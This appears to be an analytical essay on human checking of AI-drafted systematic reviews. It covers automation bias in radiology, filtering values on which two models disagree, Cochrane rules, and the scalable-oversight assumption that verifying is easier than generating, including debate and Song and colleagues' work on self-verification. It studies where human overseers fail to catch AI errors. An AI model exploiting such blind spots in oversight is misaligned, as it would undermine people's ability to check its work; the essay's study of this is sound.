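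The largest measured effects come from radiology. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested rating for each. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

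| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop of 37 to 60 percentage points overstates the harm from a wrong suggestion, because it is measured against scores with right suggestions, which presumably helped. Radiologists with no suggestion might have scored below 80%.

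*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports similar behaviour with chest X-rays, where clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after being told the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved overall performance but led people to follow its wrong suggestions on hard cases.

Rating a mammogram is more like judging risk of bias than copying a sample size, because the answer isn't stated in the source. The radiology results are therefore a reason to worry about checks on risk-of-bias ratings, but they probably overstate the problem for numbers, where a checker can open the paper and see that an entry is wrong.

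### Attention when errors are rare

As AI improves, a checker may confirm 99 correct entries for every wrong one and could easily stop looking closely. This is the least well supported of the three mechanisms discussed here.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the concern that if AI sorts scans so that a radiologist's list contains more cancers than usual, her threshold for calling a scan suspicious may shift without her noticing. If a checker's list contains hardly any errors, the checker's threshold for flagging one could shift the other way.

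In the emissions experiment, by contrast, the half of participants who first saw three correct values did about as well on the remaining seven tables as the half who first saw three wrong ones. But three tables gave participants little time to become complacent, and errors were never rare, since four of the remaining seven tables contained one.

Properly testing whether people find rare errors takes a lot of time. At an error rate of 1%, a participant has to check 2,000 values to come across 20 errors. That takes about 11 hours at 20 seconds per value, the pace of checking with Sercombe and colleagues' tool.

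Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, surveyed 63 people after a short session with a review system that stops for human approval at set points, and 22 said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking. If the same share of people approved extracted data unread and the rest found two thirds of the errors, checks would find 43% of the errors on average, leaving about 10 of the 18 instead of 6. People may act differently from how they answered the survey when their names are on the review.

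Even if checkers become less attentive, a better draft can still end up with fewer errors. If the AI got only 2 of the 200 values wrong, a checker who missed both would leave 2 errors, compared with the 6 that remain after a good check of the original draft. She would also have wasted her time, so a team in that position might do better to check only the most important values.

### Omissions

If 9 of the 18 errors were values the AI had left out, a checker who compared only the completed entries with the paper would miss at least those 9, however many times she repeated the check.

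That proportion is realistic. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* reports 164 errors by OpenAI's o3-mini, of which 83 were omissions of information in the source and only 14 were inventions.

The checked data show the same pattern. *Artificial intelligence assisted data extraction*, a study within reviews by Gartlehner and colleagues, found that AI extraction verified by a person had a recall of 89.4% and a precision of 99.2%. About 11 of every 100 values in the papers were therefore missing or wrong in the final data, while fewer than 1 in 100 of the values entered were wrong. We would expect this if checkers corrected most wrong entries but overlooked most gaps. The evidence is indirect, because the AI may have made few wrong entries to begin with.

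People working without AI missed even more items, with recall of 86.5% and precision of 98.9%. People searching a long paper for dozens of items will overlook some, whether they are filling in a blank form or checking a completed one.

### Ordinary practice as the comparison

In the same study, the AI-assisted data ended with slightly fewer errors than the human-only data (9.0% against 11.0%). This is the main evidence against assuming that assisted checking is worse than ordinary practice. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* also found higher accuracy with AI drafts, while accuracy was about the same with and without RobotReviewer.

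Human reviewers make more errors than people might expect. *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* examined 329,332 decisions by 85 reviewers and found that 10.76% were wrong, with rates from 5.76% to 21.11% depending on the clinical area and type of question. Sercombe and colleagues found that their tool was right and the human reviewer was wrong in 18 of roughly 780 fields. A checker who anchors on a correct answer makes fewer mistakes than she would working alone, so anchoring can help when most of the AI's answers are right.

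A low final error rate doesn't show that people are good at finding the AI's errors. The final rate of 9.0% could result from a draft with 12% of its items wrong and a check that found a quarter of them, or from a draft with 27% wrong and a check that found two thirds. If the team moved to papers that the AI handled badly, and 30% of the draft was wrong, the weaker check would leave 22.5% of items wrong and the stronger one 10%.

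Peng, Fan and colleagues (2025) have published the protocol for a randomised trial that will compare the efficiency and accuracy of AI-human extraction with human double extraction. If they also count the errors in the AI's draft before anyone corrects it, the trial could measure the share of those errors that people catch, as well as the time taken.

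## What makes checking cheaper, and what does it give up?

A team can make each value quicker to check or leave some values unread. Links to the source make checking quicker, but there is little independent evidence on how much time they save. Leaving values unread can save far more time. In one test, two language models agreed on 87% of the values, so people would have needed to read only the other 13%. But about 6% of the values the models agreed on were wrong.

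### Links to the source

A source link takes the checker from a value to the sentence, table or figure it came from. She still has to compare the two, but she doesn't have to search the paper first.

Elicit, a vendor, claims that source links preserve the time savings but gives no checking times to support this. The nearest evidence in its announcement is a testimonial from a review consultant, who reports checking every data point and finishing a rapid scoping review of over 100 studies in a day. In an eight-hour day, that is less than five minutes per study for the whole review, whereas checking alone took 13 minutes in the test by Sercombe and colleagues. The consultant may have needed only a few items from each study.

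The best independent timing is still from the Data Abstraction Assistant trial, where handmade links added 20 minutes per study to the combined time of the extractor and checker. Saldanha and colleagues report a median form of 121 items, so the net increase was about 10 seconds per item. If the extractor took 15 seconds to make each link (an assumed figure), the checker saved 5 seconds per item, or about 10 minutes per study. If each link took only 10 seconds, the checker saved nothing. A tool that makes the links automatically would keep any time saved by the checker without adding to the extractor's time, but we don't know which of these cases is closer to the truth.

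Links can also help people who check the review later. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) points out that an author can record the support for a claim once, but without that record, every later reader who needs the support has to reconstruct it. A handmade link that takes 15 seconds to make and saves 5 seconds per use recovers that time once three people have used it, such as the checker, a peer reviewer and someone updating the review. Ma also proposes that authors publish a map of their claims, evidence and assumptions alongside the paper. This could help with checking prose, where finding the evidence behind a sentence takes a long time, but Ma offers only a prototype and acknowledges that making the map takes expert judgement.

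A link shows the passage the tool used, even if there is a better one elsewhere. For the wrong sample size of 120, the link leads to the sentence on how many people the trial randomised, not to the flow chart showing 93. Without the link, a checker would have had to search the paper for the number and might have found the flow chart. In the Data Abstraction Assistant trial, the odds of an error were 8% higher with links than with ordinary verification, but the confidence interval runs from 1% lower to 17% higher, so this is only weak evidence that links narrow what people read. Links don't help with fields the tool left blank.

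### Checking only the disagreements

Another method is to have two models extract the same data separately, then ask a person to check the values on which the models differ and a random sample of those on which they agree. Suppose a form has 100 values that take a minute each to check, and the models agree on 85. Checking the 15 differences and 20 of the agreed values takes 35 minutes instead of 100. If 2% of the agreed values are wrong, we would expect about 1.3 errors among the 65 that nobody checks.

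The 35-minute figure is probably too low, because models tend to differ on the hard values, which take longer to check. If each value on which they differ took three minutes, the filtered check would take 65 minutes and a full check 130. The saving would then fall from two thirds to half.

The random 20 give some protection if the models share more errors than the team expects, but not much.

| Share of agreed values that are wrong | Errors expected among the 65 unread | Chance that the 20 checked include no errors |
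|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 | 67% |
| 6% | 3.9 | 29% |
| 12% | 7.8 | 8% |

Finding no errors in one paper's sample is therefore weak evidence that its other values are correct. Pooling the samples gives a much better estimate of the overall error rate. Over 40 papers, the team would check 800 agreed values, and if 16 were wrong, it could estimate the error rate at roughly 1% to 3%.

Khan and colleagues tested this kind of filter by having GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus extract 23 variables from publications on prostate cancer trials. Helms Andersen and colleagues describe the study as mimicking the usual two-reviewer process. Khan's team developed the instructions on 5 publications and tested the models on 17 others, which gave 391 answers from each model. Alone, the models were 89% and 90% accurate. They agreed on 342 answers, and 94% of those were right. On the other 49, GPT-4 Turbo was right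 41% of the time and Claude 50%.

By these figures, GPT-4 Turbo made about 29 errors among the disputed answers and about 20 among the agreed ones. If people corrected every disputed answer, they would remove nearly 60% of its errors by checking 13% of its answers. That compares well with the Data Abstraction Assistant trial, where a full check of a colleague's work seems to have removed only about a quarter of the errors. Checkers would miss some of these errors, so the actual share removed would be lower than 60%.

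Comparing the answers also takes human time. Khan and colleagues had people judge whether differently worded answers meant the same thing. Software can match numbers instantly, but a person has to decide whether "standard care" and "usual treatment plus placebo" count as the same answer.

Khan and colleagues then showed each model the other's answer to the disputed questions and asked it to check that answer against the paper. After this cross-critique, the models agreed on 25 of the 49 questions, and 76% of those 25 answers were right. A team that accepted them would have 25 fewer answers to check but would let through about 6 more errors. Because nearly one in four was wrong, these answers are among the most useful for a person to check. The extra step also cost $2.06 per publication at 2024 prices, or about $35 to save perhaps 25 minutes of checking.

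### Why two models make the same mistake

If two models were each wrong on 10% of values and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only 1%, and they would usually give different wrong answers. In practice, some errors have a common cause. Neither model may read a particular flow chart well, or the instructions might ask for "sample size" without giving a time point, and both models would reasonably enter the number randomised.

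Helms Andersen and colleagues looked at how often this happened with Elicit and ChatGPT. ChatGPT's answer was wrong or incomplete for 14 of 90 items, and Elicit's for 10. If these errors had been unrelated, we would expect them to fall on the same item once or twice, but they did so four times, all involving data in tables. In three of the four, the tools made different mistakes, so comparing their answers would have revealed a problem. In the other, both left out the change scores from the same trial. Both tools gave full answers for 70 items, so by this count a filter that accepted matching answers would have passed 71 items with one error, or 1.4%.

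That shared error was an omission, and so were nearly all of those in Khan and colleagues' study. The answers their two models agreed on had 100% precision but 92% recall. Li and colleagues found a similar problem when they merged the answers of three models, keeping the majority answer where two agreed. Missing fields made up 87.8% of all errors in their benchmark. For statistical results, the merged answers had a recall of 43%, compared with 44.5% for the best model alone. Instructions written for each review's topic helped much more, raising that model's recall to 76%.

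A team could therefore spend some of the 20 extra checks on fields that both models left blank. It would probably find more errors, but each check would take longer, and the team could no longer use the results to estimate the error rate for the other agreed values.

Running one model twice is a simpler version of the same filter. In slides on data extraction, Gartlehner reports that a repeat run agreed with the original on 93.4% of items, and that the errors fell on different variables in all but one instance. This is encouraging, but the trials were well reported and only three items were missing from the papers. A repeat run also can't reveal errors caused by the instructions, since both runs use the same ones.

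### AI as the second reviewer

A person and a model may share fewer errors than two models do. *Evaluating the AI tool Elicit as a semi-automated second reviewer* compared Elicit's answers with a person's on 602 data points from a review of psychological factors in skin conditions. Whenever Elicit and the person extracted the same information, it was correct.

Elicit was right on 81.4% of the 602 items and the person on 86.7%, so both must have been right on between 68% and 81%. If those were the items they agreed on, a second person would have had to look at the other 112 to 192. Finding no errors in at least 410 agreed items suggests that the true error rate among them is below about 1%.

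That result depends on how the researchers established the right answers, which they did by consensus. If they discussed only the items on which Elicit and the person differed, every item on which the two agreed would count as correct, even if both were wrong. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* describes the planned test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which has this limitation. An adjudicator will go back to the papers only for items on which the AI-assisted team and the human team disagree, so the test will not detect cases where both teams make the same error.

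Helms Andersen and colleagues propose that one person extract the data, the AI extract them separately, and a second person then look only at the differences. Because the first person works without seeing the AI's answers, she can't anchor on them, and an invented value can't enter the review unless somebody chooses it over hers. The second person also knows where to look, so she doesn't have to stay alert through a hundred correct entries.

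How much time this saves depends on what the team did before. Using the earlier estimates from the Data Abstraction Assistant trial, suppose one extraction takes 61 minutes and settling the differences takes 20. The first and second person would need 81 minutes in total, compared with 142 when two people extract independently. But ordinary verification took only 76 to 90 minutes, so teams that already work that way would save little or no time, though they might end up with fewer errors. A team that relied on a single extractor would need about a third more time.

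The second person may also have to check false alarms. Helms Andersen and colleagues tested only questions that had an answer in the paper, so their test couldn't measure how often the tools invent an answer when there isn't one. Each invented answer would appear as a difference, and someone would have to search the paper to rule it out. Real reviews can also produce more differences than these tests suggest. In Gartlehner and colleagues' study, the AI-assisted and human versions differed on 22.8% of items.

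Asking the AI to review the person's finished form seems to work less well than having it extract the data separately. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)*, a model proposed 38 additional excerpts for the key findings a person had extracted. Only 8 might have improved the data, and another four weren't from the source under review, including two that came from other papers. The model found no major errors in the human work, but it missed nearly all the errors the researchers had planted in a separate test, so this is weak evidence that the human work was sound.

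### Checking some items more closely than others

Teams can also decide how thoroughly to check each item based on how an error would affect the review. A wrong standard deviation can change the pooled result, so it matters more than a wrong country in the table of study characteristics. Li and colleagues propose three levels of checking based on this idea. The next table compares their targets with the best recall they measured for each type of item, and also gives the same model's precision.

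| Type of item | Target recall and precision | Best recall, with its precision | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study information | 80%, 90% | 84%, 89% | Optional unless the model reports low confidence |
| Quality assessment | 85%, 95% | 78%, 95% | A person interprets unclear cases |
| Statistical results | 90%, 95% | 76%, 95% | A person verifies the values |

No combination of model and method that they tested met both targets for any type of item, including study information, which they describe as "achievable now". They tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, so current models may well do better. A larger problem is that the lightest level depends on the model to report low confidence. The models gave a confidence level for each field they extracted, but most of their errors were fields they had missed.

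This kind of triage reduces checking time by less than it reduces the number of values checked, because the outcome numbers are usually the slowest to check. Suppose 30 of the 100 values are outcome numbers that take two minutes each, and the other 70 take half a minute each. A full check takes 95 minutes. Checking all the outcome numbers but only 10 of the others takes 65 minutes, so leaving 60% of the values unchecked saves 32% of the time.

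The evidence is mixed on whether study characteristics are safe to check lightly. In the test by Helms Andersen and colleagues, Elicit and ChatGPT gave satisfactory answers on study design in 59 of 60 cases, but in only 47 of 60 for the outcome that mattered most to each review. In Wang-Silvanto and colleagues' review of pancreatic cancer costs, accuracy was instead lowest for study characteristics (63%) and highest for the use of healthcare resources (84%). Costs, however, had the most incorrect values (25%), which fits the case for checking numbers closely. A team would do better to measure error rates on its own first few papers than to assume that descriptive items are easy.

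Some descriptive items also determine which results the review pools. In the earlier three-trial example, whether trial C belonged in the pooled result depended on when it measured symptoms. A tool that recorded six months instead of three could have changed the result without getting any outcome number wrong. Time points, doses and outcome definitions therefore need the same full check as the outcome numbers.

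### What Cochrane and its partners permit

Cochrane already has stricter extraction rules for outcome data, which two reviewers must extract independently. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* adds that Cochrane considers this highly desirable for everything else. The protocol describes two less demanding options for teams short of time or money. Two people can test the extraction form on a sample of studies until they agree closely, instead of duplicating every extraction, or one person can extract the data and have it verified.

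Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence jointly expect authors to report how they used AI and to take responsibility for the finished work. Neither their joint position nor RAISE's call for validation within each review sets the share of AI-extracted values that a person must read.

Source links fit easily within these rules because a person still checks each value. Lighter checks on study characteristics are also defensible, since Cochrane's firm requirement covers only outcome data. Using AI as the second reviewer for outcome data is harder to justify, because the rule requires two reviewers, presumably meaning two people. Accepting outcome data because two models produced the same values, without anyone reading them, is even harder to justify.

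PRISMA 2020 is a reporting checklist, so it can call for a description of a team's checking without setting how much the team must do, although Elicit's announcement says it requires teams to verify every extracted value. A useful description would include the results of any sampling. In the example with 40 papers, the team could report that two models agreed on 3,400 values, and that people read 800 of them and found 16 errors. Readers could then work out that about 52 errors probably remain among the 2,600 that nobody read.

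## Is checking a review easier than producing one, as scalable oversight assumes?

Checking extracted data is usually easier than producing it. In the timing studies, checking an AI's extraction took between about a sixth and five sixths of the time people needed to extract the data by hand. The advantage seems to shrink or disappear when the checker has to confirm that nothing is missing, though hardly anyone has timed that kind of check.

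The timing studies also test only part of the assumption, because their checkers could have done the work themselves. Scalable oversight has to handle work that people couldn't do.

### Where the assumption comes from

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) ask how to train an AI on tasks that are hard for people. If a person can do a task, the AI can learn by copying her. If she can't, she may still be able to judge the result. They compare these two cases to the computer science problem classes P and NP. A computer can solve any problem in P quickly. For a problem in NP, finding a solution may take extremely long, but a correct solution comes with a short proof that a computer can check quickly.

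Factoring a number into primes is the usual example of a problem whose answer is easier to check than to find. Someone looking for the two primes whose product is 8,633 could try dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on, and would succeed at the 24th prime, but one multiplication is enough to confirm that the answer is 89 and 97. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the same example with two 1,000-digit primes, where finding the answer is practically impossible and checking it takes a split second.

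The AI alignment researcher Jan Leike applies the idea to software in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People would struggle to find all the subtle bugs in a large AI-written program, but if another model pointed to a possible bug, they could much more easily decide whether it was one. Leike's general principle is that evaluation is easier than generation, although in this example the person evaluates only one alleged bug, not the whole program.

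Jason Wei, another AI researcher, doesn't think checking is always easier than producing. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), he notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. He adds that preparation can make checking easier, as an answer key does for a maths problem. A finished table of results similarly makes a review's prose easier to check, which may explain why checking a narrative against such a table had one of the lower ratios, 0.28.

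### The objection that easy checks are a special case

John Wentworth, who also works on AI alignment, objects that this intuition comes from a biased choice of problems. NP contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check, so the comparison doesn't show that checking is easier than solving for problems in general.

His counterexample is a computer program that eventually stops running. Anyone can write one in a single line, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop.

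One reply is that a person who delegates writing a program doesn't have to accept every program. If she can't tell whether one will stop, she can send it back and ask for a simpler one. A review team can similarly reject any extracted value that comes without a quotation, though that doesn't help with blank fields.

Another argument for the objection is that refereeing a paper seems easier than writing one partly because nobody expects a referee to find every error. Nobody expected the checks in the timing studies to find every error either. In the Data Abstraction Assistant trial, experienced people seem to have removed only about a quarter of the errors in a colleague's extraction. Catching nearly all of them would have taken longer, and some ratios below 1 could have risen above 1. Extraction by hand would also take longer if it had to meet that standard.

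In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth argues that if checking solutions is generally easy, delegation is generally workable. He thinks disagreement over this accounts for most of the difference between his views on AI and Paul Christiano's. But delegation can still save time when checking is hard, provided that doing the work is harder. The checking ratio tests only this weaker claim, since a ratio of 0.36 could mean 13 minutes of checking against 36 of production, or 13 years against 36.

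### Three claims with the same name

Researchers use "generation–verification gap" for several different claims, and evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the others. One claim is that a person can check a piece of work faster than she could produce it, which the timing studies test directly.

Scalable oversight also needs people to judge work they couldn't have done themselves. A checking ratio can't measure this, because its denominator is the time the work takes by hand, and here no such time exists. The nearest evidence in earlier sections is discouraging. When radiologists saw a wrong suggestion, the very experienced ones still rated the mammogram correctly more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. For judgements like these, the ability to spot a wrong answer seems to depend a good deal on the ability to do the task unaided.

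In a small test, Irving and colleagues had two AI agents argue for different answers to convince a weak judge, a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The competition raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. This shows that an overseer can sometimes judge answers it couldn't work out alone, but recognising a digit is much simpler than assessing a trial, and the judge wasn't a person.

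The remaining claim is that a language model judges answers better than it produces them. If so, a model could filter its own drafts before a person saw them.

### Do language models judge answers better than they produce them?

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had models write 128 answers to each question, score their own answers and keep the ones with high scores. They define the gap as the gain in accuracy:

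$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy of the answers kept} - \text{accuracy of all the answers}$$

If 60% of a model's answers to a question are right, and 70% of the ones it keeps are right, the gap is 10 percentage points. Song and colleagues also divide the gap by the room for improvement, here 40 points, which gives a relative gap of 25%.

On maths problems, the smallest models had no gap under nearly every scoring method, so filtering their own answers didn't help. Among larger models, the relative gap grew with training compute, at least when the model explained its reasoning before giving a score. When the process was repeated, the gap fell to zero after a few rounds, so the gains stopped.

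They also had one model score another's answers. The gap grew as the scoring model improved and shrank as the writing model improved. If the same holds for people checking AI drafts, a reviewer whose skills stay the same will add less as the drafts improve. This is partly because a better draft has fewer errors to remove. But Song and colleagues also expect a very accurate model's remaining errors to be subtle, which would make them harder to catch.

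Most of the models had no gap on information retrieval. For example, Qwen-2 had none on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. This might seem to imply that data extraction, which is also about facts, would have no gap either.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, argue that models can recognise facts better than they can produce them, but only for a time. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as an imaginary drug that cures an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, but with more training most became good at both and the gap closed. By this account, Qwen-2 had no gap on Natural Questions because it had already seen those facts often enough.

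That explanation would fit if Qwen-2 answered most questions correctly. It could also fit a less accurate model that knew some facts well and others not at all. But the two studies also used different tests. Song and colleagues asked models to judge their own answers, while Davidson and colleagues mostly gave them a right or wrong answer from elsewhere. A model may be less likely to reject its own mistakes, because whatever led it to write a wrong answer may also lead it to judge that answer correct.

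Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in newer commercial models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could give the final score of a basketball game from around 2013 about half the time. When they showed it a score instead, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If two people disagreed about a score and one of them was right, the model would accept only the right score in about 70% of cases (0.80 × 0.88), only the wrong one in about 2% (0.20 × 0.12), and both or neither in the rest.

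Checking could still go wrong when a fact changed. After further training on a new answer, the open models gave that answer when asked but continued to confirm the old one too. A model working from memory might similarly confirm both a trial's original result and its later correction. This is less of a problem in data extraction, where the model can read the paper, so none of these results shows how well a model would check its own extraction.

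A different model may be better at spotting a wrong answer than the model that wrote it. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how improbable one model's answer looked to a second model that read it. When a wrong answer to an exam question was paired with a right one, this measure ranked the wrong one as more suspicious 73% of the time on average, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty and 50% for guessing. The second model didn't have to be more capable than the first.

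This supports comparing two models' extractions instead of relying on one model's stated confidence. But 73% is too low for a team to read only the suspicious values, and Gorbett and Jana tested only small models, with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

### Which claims in a review come with a short proof?

Wentworth's objection suggests sorting the claims in a review by whether a correct one comes with a short proof. Irving and colleagues' notation makes the difference clear. Let $q$ be the claim and $H$ the checker's yes-or-no judgement:

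$$\exists x\; H(q, x) \qquad\qquad \forall y\; H(q, y)$$

The formula on the left means that some piece of evidence $x$ is enough to establish the claim. If the claim is that a trial randomised 120 people, $x$ is the sentence reporting that number, and the checker only has to read that sentence. The formula on the right means that the checker has to say yes for every $y$. If the claim is that a paper doesn't report side effects, $y$ stands for each passage in the paper, and the checker has to confirm that no passage mentions them.

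A checker can quickly check an inclusion by reading the passages that show how the study meets each criterion, and a quoted value by finding it in the source. If the AI supplies its data and script, the checker can also check a pooled estimate by rerunning the calculation.

"Not reported", "no other study exists" and "nothing important was omitted" are claims of the second type. The time it takes to check them depends on how much there is to read, from about 14 minutes for one paper to 39 hours for the 9,700 discarded records in the earlier example. Reading every entry in PubMed at the same speed per record would take about 142,000 hours. (A librarian doesn't prove that her search is complete either, so this isn't a reason to prefer hers to an AI's.)

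Each exclusion can be justified briefly because a study only has to fail one criterion. For example, its abstract may state that all the participants were adults when the review is about children. Checking the exclusions is still difficult because there are 9,700 of them and any could be wrong.

A short proof may also establish less than the review needs. A sentence in a trial report can prove that the trial randomised 120 people, but not that 120 is the number that belongs on the form. Rerunning a meta-analysis confirms the arithmetic, but not that those trials should have been combined.

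Risk-of-bias ratings don't fit either type, because they rest on judgement. A quotation can prove that 27 of the 120 people dropped out, but not that the risk of bias is high.

### Does this classification fit the measured ratios?

If short proofs are what make checking easy, claims with short proofs should have the lowest ratios. The table compares this prediction with the ratios from earlier sections.

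| What the checker has to confirm | Short proof? | Checking ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted values | Yes | 0.17 to 0.84 |
| Included records | Yes | 0.56 and 0.77, for choosing from ranked lists |
| Prose, compared with a finished table | Yes | 0.28 to 0.38 |
| A pooled estimate, with data and script | Yes | No timings |
| All discarded records are irrelevant | No | No timings; 0.41 and 0.78 calculated for samples |
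| A blank field is blank because the paper doesn't report the item | No | No timings |
| The search found every study | No | No timings |
| Prose, compared with the papers, leaves out nothing important | No | 0.46 to 2.36, with half of them about 0.9 |
| Risk-of-bias ratings | Rests on judgement | 0.38 to 0.92 |
| Ratings of certainty | Rests on judgement | No timings |

The ratios are in roughly the predicted order, but their ranges overlap a lot. Because the ratios come from different tools and people, comparisons within a single study are more informative. In Lai and colleagues' study of complementary medicine trials, the ratio was 0.17 for extraction and 0.57 for risk of bias. In the UK government comparison, it was 0.44 for analysing individual papers and 0.90 for synthesis and revision together. Both differences fit the prediction, although the UK figures come from only one pair of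 researchers.

Some of the ratios don't fit. ExaCT had the highest extraction ratio, 0.84, even though it highlighted the sentences behind its answers. Highlighting doesn't make corrections much faster, and it saves little time on items that are quick to extract by hand, as with Wei's 900-digit sum. By contrast, the risk-of-bias ratio of 0.38 is lower than many of the extraction ratios, possibly because manual rating is slow.

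The classification also can't predict how one stage affects another. In the UK comparison, selecting papers took longer with AI because the researcher had read less during the search, even though the decision to include a paper is quick to verify.

The biggest weakness is the lack of data on claims without short proofs. Only one of the four has measured ratios, and those include time spent improving bad writing as well as looking for omissions. Because the ratios were known before anyone could use them to test this classification, a rough fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

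Extraction software could test the classification better by recording how long a checker spends on each field. If the classification is right, checking a blank field should take longer in a long paper than in a short one, while checking a value with a good quotation should take about the same time in both.

Wei's essay also suggests that the difference will matter more as AI improves. His "verifier's law" is that AI is easier to train on tasks whose results are easier to check. If so, models should become reliable on quoted values sooner than on completeness, and a growing share of the remaining errors will be hard for checkers to see. The two-year programme that compared AI extractions with finished reviews found this kind of imbalance, but one result can't show that ease of checking caused it.

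### Can a second AI find what is missing?

There is no short way to prove that a review's list of studies is complete, but a single eligible study missing from the list proves that it isn't. A person needs only seconds or minutes to confirm that such a study is eligible.

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, use this asymmetry to compare AI models on mathematics that people may be unable to check in full. One model answers a question and others look for a specific error, such as a step that doesn't follow. A panel of models votes on each alleged error, and people decide the cases where the panel disagrees. The resulting rankings of eight models agreed well with those from conventional tests, and they stayed consistent when weaker models replaced the people. The method can prove that an answer is wrong but not that it is correct, because the search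 may miss an error.

In the debates that Irving and colleagues propose, one AI would claim that its list of studies is complete, and a rival would try to name a study it had missed. A person would then read that one record instead of 9,700. In theory, longer debates between perfect players could settle problems that computer scientists believe are much harder than those in NP. The original theory assumed that the honest player might have to take exponentially many steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that the honest player can win in far fewer steps, even against an opponent with much more computing power.

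These results assume that the rival would find any omission. If it instead has a chance $d$ of finding each missing study, and its misses are independent, the earlier formula for sampling the discarded records applies, with $d$ in place of the share that a person reads. In the review with 95 relevant studies, a rival with a 39% chance of finding each missing study would give as much assurance as a person reading 39% of the discarded records. In the review with 19 relevant studies, it would need a 78% chance for the same assurance.

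$d$ is hard to know because it refers only to studies that the first AI missed, which are probably harder to recognise than the average study. They may also share a feature, such as an abstract in a language that both models read badly, in which case the rival could miss them all. When Elicit and ChatGPT extracted the same data, they made errors on the same item about two to four times as often as expected by chance. Unpublished trials are also a limit, because neither player can produce them.

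People also spend time checking false alarms. In the earlier test, where a model suggested 38 extra excerpts for data that a person had extracted, only 8 might have improved the data. Checking all 38 would take about 15 minutes at ExaCT's estimate of 23 seconds each, or just under 2 minutes for each of those 8. That is still quick if finding each one would otherwise require reading a full paper.

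### A fixed factor and a growing number of drafts

The ratios below 1 are evidence that checking extracted data is easier than extracting it. At a ratio of 0.84, a person can check 1.2 times as many studies as she could extract by hand in the same time, and at 0.17 nearly six times as many. The gap is much larger for Sudoku puzzles and prime numbers, the examples that inspired the idea that checking is easier than producing.

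The gap between producing and checking a review probably doesn't grow with the size of the task either. As the primes get longer, finding them soon becomes impossible with known methods, while checking them stays quick. If a review has twice as many studies, extraction and checking both take about twice as long, so the ratio between them stays the same.

AI output can grow much faster than a person's capacity to check it. A person who works 1,600 hours a year could produce 16 reviews by hand at 100 hours each. With AI, she could complete about 24 at 67.8 hours each, the modelled total for a whole review. One copy of a system that takes 10.8 hours per review, the longest run time Huang and Lin reported for LUMEN, could draft about 800 in that year if running continuously. She could check 3% of them. If checking and everything else took her only 10 hours per review, she could complete 160,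 or 20%, and a second copy of the system would halve that share.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model of this imbalance. The cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, while human time limits how far the cost of checking can fall. They are most concerned about work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check, because firms then have a reason to use the output unchecked. They also suggest that early AI products succeeded in chat, images and short pieces of code because people could check the results in seconds. Their argument is theoretical and doesn't use measured checking times, but an AI's claim that its search is complete fits their description of work that is hard to check.

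Ma adds that the effort of writing a plausible survey used to keep out many unreliable ones, and AI has removed much of that effort. In October 2025, the main preprint server for computer science began requiring survey articles to pass peer review before posting. Ma argues that better models alone wouldn't solve the problem, because careless authors could keep using worse ones.

The number of unchecked drafts matters less to a guideline panel that needs one particular review. If AI reduces the human work on that review from 100 hours to 68, the panel saves 32 hours however many other drafts exist. It matters more to editors and readers, who must decide which of the 800 drafts to trust when people have checked only about 24.
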